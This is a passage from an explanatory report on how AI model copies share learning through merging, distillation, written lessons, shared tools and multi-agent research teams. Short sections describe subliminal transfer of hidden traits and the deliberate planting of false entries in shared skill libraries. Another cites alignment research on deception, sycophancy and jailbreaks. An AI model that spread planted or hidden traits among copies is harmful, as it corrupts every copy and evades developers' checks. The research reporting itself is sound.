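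The table shows what share of the specialists' average gain a combined model kept in four experiments. The figures for Yuan and colleagues and for *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) are calculated from their published scores.

| | Specialists | Averaging | Adding task vectors | TIES | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3 | 33% | 86% | – | 94% (distillation) |
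| Liang and colleagues | 6 | 24% | 37% | 42% | 97% (distillation) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | – | 61% | 72% | 113% (selective averaging) |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | – | – | – | 94% (fitting each layer) |

Yang and colleagues combined a math specialist and a coding specialist without further training. Each specialist answered 256 practice problems and was then run on its good answers again while software recorded the inputs to each layer. The researchers then calculated the weights for each layer that best reproduced both specialists' outputs on those inputs. The combined model averaged 61.1% on seven tests, compared with 59.8% for the math specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. On one hard math competition, it scored 5 points below the math specialist.

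According to *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a careful form of merging has approximately the same goal as distillation, but the approximation holds near the starting weights. This may explain why a merging calculation could replace training in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, whose specialists had barely moved from their starting weights. Merging failed badly in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, whose specialists had gone through much more training.

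The methods also differ in how much they delay sharing. Simple merging takes little more than arithmetic, and the method of Yang and colleagues takes a few hours on one chip per specialist. The full recipe of Liang and colleagues took 585 chip-hours, or about 18 hours on the 32 chips they used, not counting the time to train the specialists. This is far slower than sending a file, but faster than a person could learn six new specialties.

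### Why a shared starting model matters

Merging normally requires models that started from the same weights. Networks that started from different random weights can learn the same skill but store it in different places. Suppose unit 1 detects missing brackets and unit 2 detects misspelled names in one network, and the two units are swapped in another. Both networks work equally well, but averaging their weights produces two units that each partly detect both errors. Hitit and colleagues note that merging models from different bases requires matching up their units first.

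A common origin also helps in distillation, which doesn't combine weights. Ma and colleagues replaced the math specialist they had used as a teacher with a much larger and stronger model of different origin. The student then scored 45.6% on a math competition, compared with 51.5% under the specialist and about the same as before distillation. With another version of the training formula, its score fell to 0.9%. At the start of training, the outside teacher's predictions differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's had.

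This experiment tried only one outside teacher, and models can learn from unrelated models in other ways. Ma and colleagues had already used answers from another company's model to teach their starting model to follow instructions. But such answers give the student less information than the specialist's probabilities for every token.

The need for a common origin gives AI copies an advantage over unrelated AI systems, but it conflicts with the need for variety. If developers make their AI research teams more varied, as Trammell expects, combining what the copies learn will take more work.

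### Learning new skills without losing old ones

A single model that learns skills one after another has the same problem as a merge, and this leads to catastrophic forgetting. In the three-weight example, learning skill A raises weight 1 by 0.4. If the model then trains only on skill B, training lowers that weight, and there are no examples of skill A left to raise it again.

Ma and colleagues also trained a model on their three fields in turn, first instruction following, then math, then software engineering. It ended with 98% of the specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57% in math, which had gotten worse during the software engineering training. Forgetting can thus be very uneven, so testing one old skill may tell researchers little about another.

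Soltoggio and colleagues list three common ways to protect a model's old skills during new training. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, regularization discourages weight changes that would damage old skills, and parameter isolation gives each skill its own weights.

Liang and colleagues use methods similar to the first two. A frozen copy of the student's starting point serves as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far. The student also repeats tasks it got wrong. The student kept 91% of the specialists' gain with both methods, 61% without the frozen teacher, and 85% without the repeated tasks.

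Even then, improving one skill could harm another. When the researchers raised general reasoning to its specialist's level, the model's score in another field fell from 100.2% to 96.6% of that field's specialist's score. They recovered most of the loss by using that specialist as a teacher again. The final model reached at least 98.9% of the specialist's score in every field. Recent methods can therefore nearly eliminate forgetting across a few skills, if the developer has saved the specialists and tests every skill.

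Learning from many copies would require repeating this process many times. Ma and colleagues ran a second round, training new math and instruction-following specialists from the combined model and distilling those too. The combined model's share of the original specialists' gain rose from 94% to 99%. Its software engineering score, which they hadn't tried to improve, barely changed. These results are encouraging, but small losses could add up over many more rounds. If a skill shrank by 1% each round, only 37% of it would be left after a hundred rounds.

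Giving each skill its own weights avoids this problem. In the SKILL experiment of 2023, Yunhao Ge, Laurent Itti and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 102 AI agents each learn a different image-recognition task. All the agents had the same large, frozen network, and each trained only a small module for its own task. They then exchanged modules, along with information that helped them choose the right module for a new image. Every agent could then do all 102 tasks, and the group learned nearly 102 times as fast as one agent learning the tasks one after another.

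SKILL comes closer than the merging experiments to the ideal of copies that pool everything they learn. But its tasks were separate from the start, so no agent had to wait for another's results before starting, and no two learned the same thing. Choosing the right module for an image is also easier than solving a research problem that needs several skills at once.

### Unwanted traits in shared updates

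Copies can also pass on traits that nobody meant to share. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on those numbers. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favorite animal. Researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small open models from other companies.

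Cloud and colleagues generally found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model. One explanation is that the weights that affect the number sequences also affect many other things. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights in general slightly toward the teacher's, and so moves it toward the teacher's traits. Training an unrelated model on the same numbers would move its weights in some other direction.

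*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that harmless-looking training data may cause unintended behavior. Developers therefore can't vet data just by reading it. The paper also finds that traits transfer in clusters, with similar traits rising together at first and separating later in training. Someone who tests for one unwanted trait should look for related ones too.

It isn't clear how common the problem would be in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If so, developers could reduce the risk by training all the weights, but skills would then take more compute to produce and be harder to send. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

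Merging weights gives a developer even less to inspect, since a task vector is a long list of numbers. The developer can still test the updated model's behavior, but will miss any trait no one thought to test for. Once a developer has identified a trait, subtracting its task vector may help remove it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model, which cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Using a teacher model with a different origin from the student's should make hidden transfer less likely, but in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, such a teacher also failed to pass on its math skills.

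## Experiments on sharing experience without changing weights

To merge or distill specialists, a developer has to train them first and then check that the combined model still has its old skills. Copies can skip the training by sharing written lessons, records of past attempts or small programs. Any model can use these, whatever its weights, and a developer can read the lessons and delete bad ones.

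### From an attempt to a lesson

Most of these systems record an attempt at a task, judge whether it succeeded, extract a lesson, store it, and retrieve it when a copy faces a similar task. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version on Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. After each task, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. It then reviewed its record of the attempt and wrote down what had gone right or wrong and what to do in similar cases. One lesson was to look up attendees' addresses in the contacts app before emailing them. When a new task arrived, another model rated the stored lessons for relevance and added the top 20 to the agent's instructions.

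The agent gathered lessons from 244 tasks in eight simulated worlds. It then used them in two new worlds with the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. It succeeded 56.1% of the time, 7.8 percentage points more than without the lessons. The lessons mainly made it more reliable, as the share of tasks it completed in all three tries rose by 8 to 11 points, while the share it completed at least once rose less. The test had only 76 tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

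Giving the agent full records of past attempts instead of lessons lowered its success rate to 46.4%, slightly below the rate with no help. Mirtaheri and colleagues had found that such records helped a lot, but their agent stayed in the same code repository or database, where the recorded details remained true. In a new environment, the names and files in old records mostly distract the agent.

The lessons helped less on a second benchmark, in customer service, raising the success rate from 36.7% to 38.0%. They slightly lowered it in telecom support, where the agent has to guide customers through fixing their own devices. Allard and colleagues suspect that customers behave too unpredictably for lessons from earlier conversations to apply to new ones.

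Models can learn to write better lessons. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) used two copies of a small model. One copy, the actor, attempted tasks. The other, the reflector, read records of three or five attempts and rewrote the actor's instructions. During training, the reflector proposed several rewrites, the actor repeated the same tasks with each, and the reflector's reward was the actor's average score. In the final tests, the actor got new tasks after every rewrite.

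One reflector trained on four kinds of household chore in a text-based world, then had to help with two other kinds. When the task was to cool an object and put it away, the actor succeeded 13.3% of the time with its original instructions, 42.4% with the best rewrite by an untrained reflector, and 49.2% with the best by a trained one. Training improved the results in 11 of 12 comparisons on unfamiliar kinds of task, including some in simple grid games. The scores for rewrites are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of ten rewrites using the same tasks they reported results on, though they did this for both trained and untrained reflectors.

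The skill of writing useful lessons carried over only partly to a different benchmark. A reflector trained on the grid games with five attempts at a time beat the untrained model on four of six kinds of household chore, but one trained with three attempts at a time did worse on all six. Still, the skill seems to be partly general. If a developer trained it into the weights that all copies use, every copy would write more useful lessons for the others.

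### Agents that share their tools

Agents can also store what they learn as code. An agent consists of a model and a program that gives the model tools and decides the order of steps. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite this program without changing the model's weights.

Their system keeps an archive of all working agents and picks two parents in each round. It ranks agents by

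score = performance × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent can solve differs from those of the four agents most like it. Both parents see a shared pool containing, for each of them, the changes made to its program so far, its attempt at a task it couldn't solve, a log of every step in that attempt, and the result. Each then decides what to improve and produces a modified version of itself, which joins the archive if it runs and can do basic coding.

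The researchers compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which one parent produces one child and has access only to its own history. Both systems used the same models, and the earlier one ran for twice as many rounds so that both produced the same number of agents. The table shows the percentage of coding tasks the best agents solved.

| | First agent | Best agent without sharing | Best agent with sharing |
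|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 20.0 | 56.7 | 71.0 |
| Polyglot (writing code in several languages) | 38.2 | 68.3 | 88.3 |

Both systems switched to a stronger model partway through, which probably explains some of the improvement over the first agent but doesn't affect the comparison between them. The new system also favors unusual parents, so sharing may not be the only reason for its lead.

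The history of individual tools is good evidence that sharing caused much of the improvement. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the gains on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, and five of those came from different parents. The best agent in the other system had five. Other agents in that system had invented the missing four, but the best agent never received them. Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers inserted bugs into an agent's program, a pair with one bug-free member fixed them in 1.4 rounds on average, while a lone agent needed 5.

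The improvements carried over when the researchers replaced the coding model with several others from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model did better on both benchmarks with the evolved program than with the original. The useful changes were mostly to tools and the order of work, which don't depend on one model's quirks.

The sharing system got better results from the same number of agents in half as many consecutive rounds, as one would expect if sharing reduces the loss from working in parallel. But only two agents shared at a time, and each round built on earlier ones. A thousand agents working at once might duplicate far more of each other's work.

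### An agent's own memory and other agents' memories

An agent can benefit from rereading its own lessons, so to measure the benefit of sharing, researchers have to compare an agent that has only its own lessons with one that also has other agents' lessons. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with simulated groups of users who each had their own copy of an agent. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made it with a system in which each agent keeps detailed lessons for itself and adds to a shared store a version that omits the original question and answer. The system merges near-duplicates and ranks shared lessons partly by how well other agents did when they used them.

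The table gives scores out of 100. The figures for Hu and colleagues are averages over four models, calculated from their published results. In their errands and coding tests, each agent always knew its own user's preferences.

| | No lessons | Own lessons | Own and others' lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (Hu and colleagues) | 36.0 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| Errands for a user (Hu and colleagues) | 22.0 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
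| Coding to a user's rules (Hu and colleagues) | 64.6 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Research questions (XferAgent) | 48.2 | 46.8 | 52.2 |

Other agents' lessons added a modest 1 to 5 points in each of the four tests. In two of the tests, an agent's own lessons added more.

Li and colleagues tested XferAgent on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. The agent answered 145 correctly without lessons, 141 with only its own, 153 with only other agents' lessons, and 157 with both. Removing the shared lessons lowered the score by 5.3 percentage points, and removing the agent's own lowered it by 1.3. The shared lessons therefore contributed more, although Li and colleagues write that the agent's own experience did.

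Small differences on this benchmark may be due to chance. In a separate test with 45 questions, the researchers changed two settings in ways that turned out not to affect which lessons the agent received, yet its accuracy still varied between 47% and 58%. XferAgent's advantage over an agent without memory was also small in two other tests: 4.0 points on household tasks and 3.3 points, or two problems out of 60, on coding.

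Hu and colleagues also tested when sharing helps by keeping the web tasks the same but changing which user had done which ones. When agents had no experience of their own with the website in a task, other agents' lessons added 4.1 points. When they had such experience for half of the tasks, sharing added 1.3 points. When they had it for nearly all of them, sharing made almost no difference (−0.1 points).

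Sharing thus mainly gives an agent experience it lacks. A thousand copies doing the same routine job would soon have little to teach one another, although a new copy could start with everything they know. Research might benefit more, because researchers keep meeting situations that are new to them. But a lesson also has to fit the new situation, and *MemCo* (2026) notes that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment.

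Lessons may also improve when more agents contribute. XferAgent's average accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40% with two agents to 47% with four and 55% with eight. Each agent brought lessons from 20 questions, so larger groups also drew on more experience, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more experience. A developer who runs more copies would get both.

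### How shared lessons go wrong

An agent can learn a false lesson if it misjudges its own work. *S³Gym* (2026) tested this with seven models in seven text-based games. While practicing, the models estimated how many points each move would earn but never saw the real score. In five games, they correctly judged whether a move earned points 82–88% of the time, though this was made easier by the fact that most moves in these games earn nothing. Accuracy fell to 67% in a game about trusting other players and 50% in a chess puzzle about keeping track of pieces. In the chess puzzle, the models expected points and got none for 37% of their answers.

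How accurately a model judged its moves during a stretch of practice had almost no correlation with how much it improved on the next test (−0.01). A player can know that a move failed without knowing what to do instead.

Flawed experience can do more harm when agents share it. Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations on websites with agents' own imperfect attempts. Success fell by 5.9 points for agents that shared lessons and by 1.5 points for agents that didn't. The shared lessons were usually about the same website as the task, so an agent had more reason to follow them.

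True lessons can also do harm if they don't fit the task. On the GAIA questions, five other memory systems scored 0.7 to 6.3 points below the agent with no memory. XferAgent's own gain disappeared when the researchers stopped ranking lessons by past results. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, some agents applied them to the wrong user, even though the software labeled each preference with its user and included instructions against doing this.

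These problems get worse as the memory grows. Allard and colleagues found that randomly chosen lessons helped most when the agent received 40 to 60 of them, and that the agent did worse with more. In the coding test by Hu and colleagues, a store that kept every lesson grew to between 462 and 493 entries. Stores that agents could edit held between 1 and 40 entries and led to better scores in all three groups of tasks, and the store with a single entry led to the best score.

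Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tracked an agent's skill library over five rounds. In each round, the agent attempted 50 computer tasks, then wrote down new skills from them. It had the whole library in its context in the next round. Its success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since each rate had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

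Deleting eight harmful skills raised the success rate by only 2 points, because the agent had read them while writing later skills, which repeated the same mistakes. For example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led to two more faulty ones. After the researchers deleted the original, the agent still failed four of seven related tasks. Deleting every skill written under a bad one's influence recovered just over half of the loss, but real libraries usually don't record which skills influenced which.

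Checking skills before they enter the library worked much better. Shang and colleagues tested each new skill by having the agent do other tasks with and without it, and had a model look for made-up or contradictory advice. They added only skills that improved the library as a whole. With this filter, the success rate rose every round and reached 72% with only 37 skills. On 25 new tasks the gain was smaller, from 32% with three basic skills to 44%. The library also raised the success rates of four other models by 8 to 16 percentage points, or two to four tasks each.

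Such tests lengthen the sharing delay because they take as long as the trial tasks. If a lesson is about how to run week-long experiments, a proper test could take weeks.

Someone might also plant false entries on purpose. According to *EVOMAL* (2026), such entries can persist and spread in some agents' skill libraries even after the original is gone. One bad entry can reach every copy that reads the library, though written entries can at least be inspected, unlike the hidden traits that models can pick up through subliminal learning.

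### Exchanging internal activations

Passing activations or caches instead of text saves time, because the sender doesn't have to write a message one token at a time. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) made teams of identical models about four times as fast as teams that communicated in text, and 2.8 to 4.6 points more accurate.

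The gain in accuracy may not have come from the information in the messages. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, replaced each message with one about an unrelated question. In one test of that method, communication had raised accuracy by 4.9 points, and replacing the messages reduced the gain by only 0.6 points. In another method, for two different models, a gain of 15.4 points shrank by only 0.4. Most of the benefit apparently came from the added machinery or processing. This matches what Cheng and colleagues found when they passed a cache from the wrong question between copies.

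The content matters more when the sender has read something the receiver hasn't. Rossi and colleagues had three copies of a model read different Wikipedia articles, at least 120,000 tokens in all, and pass what they found to a fourth copy. The fourth copy sent the others its question, and they returned only the parts of their reading most relevant to it. Sending the full caches would have been impractical because, for a model with 8 billion weights, they would take up about 18 gigabytes and leave the fourth copy no room to write its answer.

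With four families of models, this method was 7 to 21 points more accurate than written reports and 1.3 to 8 times as fast. The reports sometimes left out facts that the fourth copy needed. But the method could send most of the selected material as ordinary words from the articles without losing anything. Much of its advantage may therefore come from quoting the articles instead of summarizing them, which copies can also do in text.

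Exchanging caches is harder between different models. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), replacing a model's cache with one from a different model lowered its score on multiple-choice questions to about chance for every pair of models but one. Blending the two caches worked better, and the receiver could start answering 12 times sooner than with a text message. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) instead trained a translator between models, which was 2.5 times as fast as text and gave 3–5% better results. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) say in *Latent Cache Flow* that this translator works only if both models have read the same text, so it can't pass on anything new. Their own translator avoids this limit and was 8.5 times as fast as text.

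Wu and colleagues showed that a trained translator can carry useful content between models. Their method sends a small model the activations that a larger model produces while drafting an answer. The small model scored 37% on a test of general knowledge alone, 78% with these messages, and 36% with messages about the wrong questions. In 33 of 35 comparisons, it also did better with the messages than with the same draft as text. But it received help with each question, so these results don't show that it learned to answer such questions alone.

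### Whether tacit skill survives being written down

Patel expected that AI copies could pass on even tacit knowledge, but written summaries preserve only some of it. *S³Gym* tested models with their own summaries of their practice games and, separately, with the full record of their moves. Across 49 combinations of model and game, the summary led to more improvement in 25, the full record in 21, and neither in 3.

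Whether summaries or full records worked better depended largely on the game. Summaries did better on average in Tetris, for instance, where a player can state a useful rule such as keeping the surface of the blocks low and free of holes. Full records did better in Minesweeper, Snake and Plants vs. Zombies, where the right move depends on exact positions or timing. One of the strongest models wrote sensible advice for Plants vs. Zombies about building defenses early, but the advice didn't cover which lane to defend at a given moment, and the model's score then fell from 38.7 to 32.3.

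Training on the same kind of experience wasn't a reliable alternative. *S³Gym* also trained a model with 8 billion weights on its practice games. The model improved a lot in the game about trust, didn't improve in three others, and got much worse at Plants vs. Zombies, where its score fell from 23 to 6. The training relied on the model's own judgments of its moves, which may partly explain the poor results.

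A group can sometimes avoid explaining a skill by building it into a tool. The coding agents in the experiment by Weng and colleagues didn't have to describe good habits to one another, because they could copy the programs that enforced them. Similarly, the car plant's second shift benefited from the first shift's experience through changes to the assembly line.

Copies of one model also need to explain less to each other than people do, because they already share the tacit skills from training. If one copy has learned something new that it can't put into words, an operator can duplicate its whole session, though this doesn't combine what two copies have learned.

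So rules, facts and procedures can be passed on fairly well in writing, but a feel for timing or for unusual cases mostly can't, unless the reader also gets full records from a very similar setting. Research probably requires both kinds of knowledge. A copy could easily write down that a certain training method fails on large models, but it would have more trouble explaining why one experiment looks more promising than another. None of these studies tested whether copies can share that kind of judgment.

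## Experiments on whether more AI researchers make more progress

A lesson that helps one copy with its next task may add little to what a thousand copies achieve together, and takeoff models depend on that combined achievement. To measure it, researchers vary how many agents work on a problem, or whether the agents can see each other's results, and record how much progress the group makes.

The budget affects what such an experiment can show. Some researchers divide a fixed budget among the agents, so each member of a team of four gets a quarter of what a single agent would. This shows whether a team achieves more than a single agent on the same total budget. Others give every agent the same budget, so a larger team spends more in total. Forecasters mostly need the second comparison, because they want to know how much faster research goes when a company runs more AI researchers.

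### Teams that do worse than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with the same total computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and software combined their outputs at the end. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams let the agents talk to each other directly, and hybrid teams did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark.

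Centralized teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On PlanCraft, a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Those tasks left little room for improvement, and coordination still used part of the budget. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in results.

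*AutoSwarm* (2026) reports a retest of the four team designs on a small version of PlanCraft. Independent agents succeeded 70.1% of the time, a single agent 60.7%, and the three designs with communication 39% to 52%. The independent design had done worst on this game in Kim and colleagues' study but did best in this one. The studies used different agents, which may explain the reversal. In both, the teams that communicated did worse than a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains leveled off or reversed as the number of agents grew. Explanations include repeated outputs, a lack of variety and rising coordination overhead.

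### Problems where sharing helps

Sharing can help a lot more when a problem has several steps and the agents can check whether each step worked. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could not solve most of the games, although newer models solve them easily.

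All the agents on a team were identical and had equal budgets. Each agent had to claim an approach that no other agent had claimed, and it logged its findings in a shared folder. It could adopt another agent's approach only if that approach had clearly done better. The table shows how often a group finished a game, averaged over 25 games.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working separately | 1.4% | 2.2% |
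| Sharing findings | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the sharing team | 13 | 33 |

The sharing teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. But matching their results with separate agents would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three used, and 4.9 times as many as the team of five used. Separate agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens.

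A simple calculation shows why sharing can help this much. Suppose a game requires three insights, and each agent has a 20% chance of finding each one. A single agent finds all three 0.8% of the time. With five separate agents, the chance that at least one finds all three is 3.9%. If the five share every insight, only one of them needs to find each, and the chance of having all three rises to 30%. In the experiment, too, sharing helped most with the last levels. Compared with separate agents, sharing teams of five came within five levels of the end 1.2 times as often, but finished 3.6 times as often.

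However, these averages depend on very few games, because teams of five ever finished only four of the 25. In one of those four, sharing teams succeeded 65% of the time, although no agent had succeeded in 64 solo attempts. That game alone contributed 2.6 of the 8.0 percentage points.

Park and colleagues found similar benefits on two problems closer to research. The first was to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it 99.4% accurate. Over 96 hours, a team of four agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. On the second, a packing problem, the best sharing team scored 0.945, compared with 0.893 for the best separate agent. But on computer tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better, two sharing agents did no better than two separate ones.

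In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to enlarge the energy gap that protects an exotic state of electrons. A larger gap could let the state survive at higher temperatures. In one theoretical model, 18 agents that combined partial results through a shared message board enlarged the gap by a factor of 10.6, while six isolated agents enlarged it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2.

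Several agents contributed to the best solution. One improved the gap by a factor of 1.3, and another raised this to 2.4 with a rule that other agents had helped to explain and test. A third then combined the useful terms that six agents had found and eventually reached 10.6. A large gain required changing two kinds of terms together, which the sharing agents did in 45% of their requests and the isolated agents in less than 1%.

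Each sharing agent used fewer tokens than an isolated one, but there were three times as many sharing agents. Eighteen isolated agents would have been a fairer comparison, although to match the sharing group, the best of them would have had to do over three times as well as the best of the six. *ENPIRE* (2026) likewise reports that adding agents greatly cut the time needed to find a good way to control robots. The agents copied successful training recipes from each other, but each new agent also came with its own robot, so the extra robots could also have sped up the work.

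### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has had groups of agents do research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The agents worked in separate environments but posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code.

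The agents' score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 23% in seven days by tuning existing methods. The agents reached 97% in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method brought no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

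All nine agents could read the forum, so the result doesn't show how much sharing helped. Wen and colleagues did compare three ways to share findings. The agents did best when every finding was copied into their own workspace, where they could browse and come across findings they wouldn't have searched for. When they had a searchable database, they mostly searched by keyword.

A later experiment did remove the forum. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in small models. Each agent could see a ranking of all the methods tried so far and build on the others' code. Human researchers, 28 in total, had proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.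 The humans had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise it.

Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, without the forum. The best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when the agents could share. This 6-point difference is weak evidence that sharing helped, because each figure comes from only one run and results varied by more than this between runs of the same setup. In another run, the agents had the forum and a prepared literature review but no internet access, and they closed 29.4% of the gap. Losing the internet is unlikely to have made them better, so a difference of 6 points could easily be chance.

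### Why copies settle on the same ideas

Copies with the same weights and instructions tend to propose the same ideas. Two copies rarely write identical plans, because language models choose each token partly at random, but both draw from the same set of likely ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods against sycophancy, and 98% of these trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% of the proposed methods used one family of training methods. Both approaches are prominent in the existing literature, which all the agents had read.

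To measure variety, researchers sort the proposals into families and calculate their entropy:

entropy = − sum over families of p × log₂(p)

Here p is a family's share of the proposals. Entropy is 0 bits if all the proposals belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy.

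Chen and colleagues used this measure to track 21 teams of five agents working on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Teams began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 families, when each agent started from a different human idea, and at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, when all five started from the same idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, in the second half of the work.

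Sharing results can speed up this convergence. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested teams on eleven optimization problems using older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell 27% in a single round, from 0.315 to 0.229. On five of seven problems, an agent asked to merge the proposals copied the best one at least 80% of the time, rather than combining the best parts of several.

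Sharing full solutions did less harm to teams of identical models, which had little variety to lose. When each agent revised the previous one's solution, scores on a 0-to-1 scale rose by 0.05 for teams of identical models and fell by 0.02 for mixed teams. So if a developer makes its copies different, letting them read each other's full solutions could undo much of the benefit.

A team can also get stuck as its history grows. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of AI research agents that converged on a single collection of training text, and compares this to an "idea basin", a small set of ideas that an agent keeps returning to. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents made smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew. On a task to speed up a program, single agents spent two thirds of their budget on turns in which they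 proposed nothing, nearly always because they had decided that no further progress was possible. One agent declared that 1,710 processor cycles was the practical limit, but a team later got the program down to 1,077.

Convergence isn't always bad, since a team should concentrate on a method that works, and one family can contain many methods. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely their agents explored and how much progress they made. A large group may explore a lot in total even if its members overlap. In the physics project, 18 sharing agents used 38 distinct strategies in their first two hours, while two isolated agents used six. The larger group's breadth came from its size, since it used about two strategies per agent and the isolated agents used three each on average.

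### Keeping a team's ideas apart

The simplest way to keep agents from concentrating on the same few approaches is to start them in different directions. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of agents, which received no suggestions, soon concentrated on a few approaches and progressed more slowly, although according to Anthropic it still reached almost three times the human score.

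In Chen and colleagues' 21 teams, by contrast, neither a shared starting idea nor five different ones improved the final score, and the teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead. The two studies used different problems, so both results could be right. But Chen and colleagues ran seven teams of each type, while Wen and colleagues ran one team with suggestions and one without, so the evidence that different starting points help is weaker than it looks.

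Another option is to delay sharing, so that each agent develops a proposal before seeing any others. In the tests by Ann and colleagues, this was the only team method that didn't lower the scores of mixed teams, though it raised them by only 0.016. They also suggest, but didn't test, sharing only scores or reasons for failure instead of full solutions. Using several models might help too, because different models did best on different problems. But excluding one problem cut the estimated benefit of mixing models from 0.188 to 0.014.

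Developers can also reject unoriginal proposals. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as surprising, the winning methods were more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In longer test conversations, the novel method was much better than the usual one at preventing power seeking but worse at preventing sycophancy.

Tan and colleagues had agents periodically forget everything except the best solution so far. They took groups that had stopped improving on a programming contest problem and gave each agent 30 more attempts. The table shows how much the best score rose.

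| | Kept all records | Kept only the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four sharing agents | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Forgetting also cut the cost by 38% to 49%, because the agents had less to reread. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the sharing team's gain varied so much that its lead over the separate agents could be chance. Still, the result suggests that a larger record of experience isn't always better. The best solution already contained most of what the agents had learned, and the rest of the record mainly made them less likely to try something new.

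All these remedies change the agents' instructions, information or choice of model. None of the experiments tested whether fine-tuning copies differently, as Trammell expects developers to do, would keep their ideas different.

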